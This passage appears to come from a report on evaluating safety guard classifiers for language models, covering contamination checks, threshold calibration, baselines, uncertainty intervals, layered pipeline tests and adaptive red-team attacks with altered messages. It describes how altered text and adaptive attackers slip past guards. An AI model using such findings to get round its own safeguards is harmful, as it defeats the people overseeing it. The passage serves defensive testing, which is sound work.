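Górski and colleagues' check for test prompts in the training data could detect only exact matches, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It would miss a training text with one changed letter, so a test of altered text also needs a search for near-duplicates. Even that search can't detect prompts that share only a style. Górski and colleagues had written some of their training prompts in the style of their main adversarial benchmark, which made the test easier for their classifier than an unfamiliar one would have been, even though none of the benchmark's 520 prompts appeared in the training data.

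### Fixing the threshold before the test

Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, report that people often use a default threshold of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task. A guard may rank attacks above harmless messages and still score many attacks below the threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) attributes this problem to poorly calibrated scores. Developers should therefore choose the threshold on separate data that includes harmless text and keep it the same for every test set.

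Górski and colleagues show how fitting a classifier's thresholds without harmless text can affect it. They fitted one set of thresholds on part of their adversarial benchmark, where 505 of the 520 prompts are labelled "crime" and none is safe, and another on a mixture of safe and harmful text. They kept the classifier's weights the same.

| Thresholds fitted on | Safe text flagged | Macro F1, adversarial prompts | Macro F1, mixed text |
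|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts only | 100% | 0.700 | 0.742 |
| Safe and harmful text | 5.5% | 0.496 | 0.952 |

The fitting data contained no safe text that could be flagged by mistake, so a low crime threshold carried almost no penalty, and the fitting program set it to 0.025. After the accompanying adjustment to the scores, a typical safe text had a crime score of about 0.3, well above the threshold. The classifier therefore flagged every safe text, so its 0.700 came from an unusable guard. The usable thresholds gave 0.496, also the starting point for the normalisation tests described earlier.

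The 5.5% is probably optimistic as well, because the safe texts used to measure it were similar to the training data. On the two outside benchmarks mentioned earlier, the same thresholds flagged more than half of the harmless texts. The 5.5% also comes from only about 870 texts, which gives a 95% range of roughly 4% to 7%.

Guards also need to be tuned in the same way before they are compared. Baszta scored a macro F1 of 0.699 after tuning, while Bielik Guard scored 0.619 at its default threshold. When the researchers tuned both guards on the same data, Bielik Guard scored 0.782 and Baszta 0.712, though that gap could have been due to chance.

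A trivial classifier is also a useful baseline. On this benchmark, one that labelled every prompt "crime" reached a micro F1 (which counts all label decisions together) of 0.910, compared with 0.903 for Bielik Guard and 0.929 for Baszta. Micro F1 therefore barely distinguished either guard from a classifier that ignores its input.

### Running the test and reporting uncertainty

Testing the same messages in clean and altered form measures the drop in detection more precisely than comparing two unrelated sets. Suppose a guard catches 460 of 500 harmful messages when they are clean and 420 when they are altered. If it catches 50 only in clean form and 10 only in altered form, the detection rate drops by 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 11. If the two sets had contained different messages, the interval would have been about 4 to 12. Altered versions of the same message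 tend to succeed or fail together, so the calculation should treat them as one group.

Results need to be separate for each language and kind of alteration, and small groups need particular care. If a guard flags none of 50 harmless Hungarian messages, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%.

The tester should run the complete pipeline, then repeat the test with one layer removed at a time to find out what each contributes. Running every layer on every test message, even after one has blocked it, also shows which layers miss the same attacks.

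The rules for counting have to be clear before the test starts, including whether a case sent to human review counts as caught. In Yang's study, one judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. This choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. Sending flagged messages to review doesn't protect anyone if no one is available to review them.

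### Checking the target and letting someone attack

Testers can check whether the target model still understands altered text by asking it to restate harmless messages altered in the same way. If the messages are meant for people, testers can ask people to restate them instead. If 60 of 200 altered messages pass the guard and the target understands 30 of those, the guard's miss rate is 30%, but only 15% of the attempts succeed against the whole system. Both figures are worth reporting because the operator may later switch to a target that understands more of the altered messages.

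Fixed test sets are a poor measure of how a defence handles adaptive attackers, as the retraining experiments showed. Someone who knows the rules, thresholds and layer order should therefore attack the complete pipeline, with a set number of attempts per message. The tester should report the success rate for a single attempt and for the full set of attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that attacking each safeguard separately doesn't predict how the whole system will perform, because one safeguard may catch a prompt that gets past another. Their guard's results of 3% and 19% are also a good reason to use more than one attack method.
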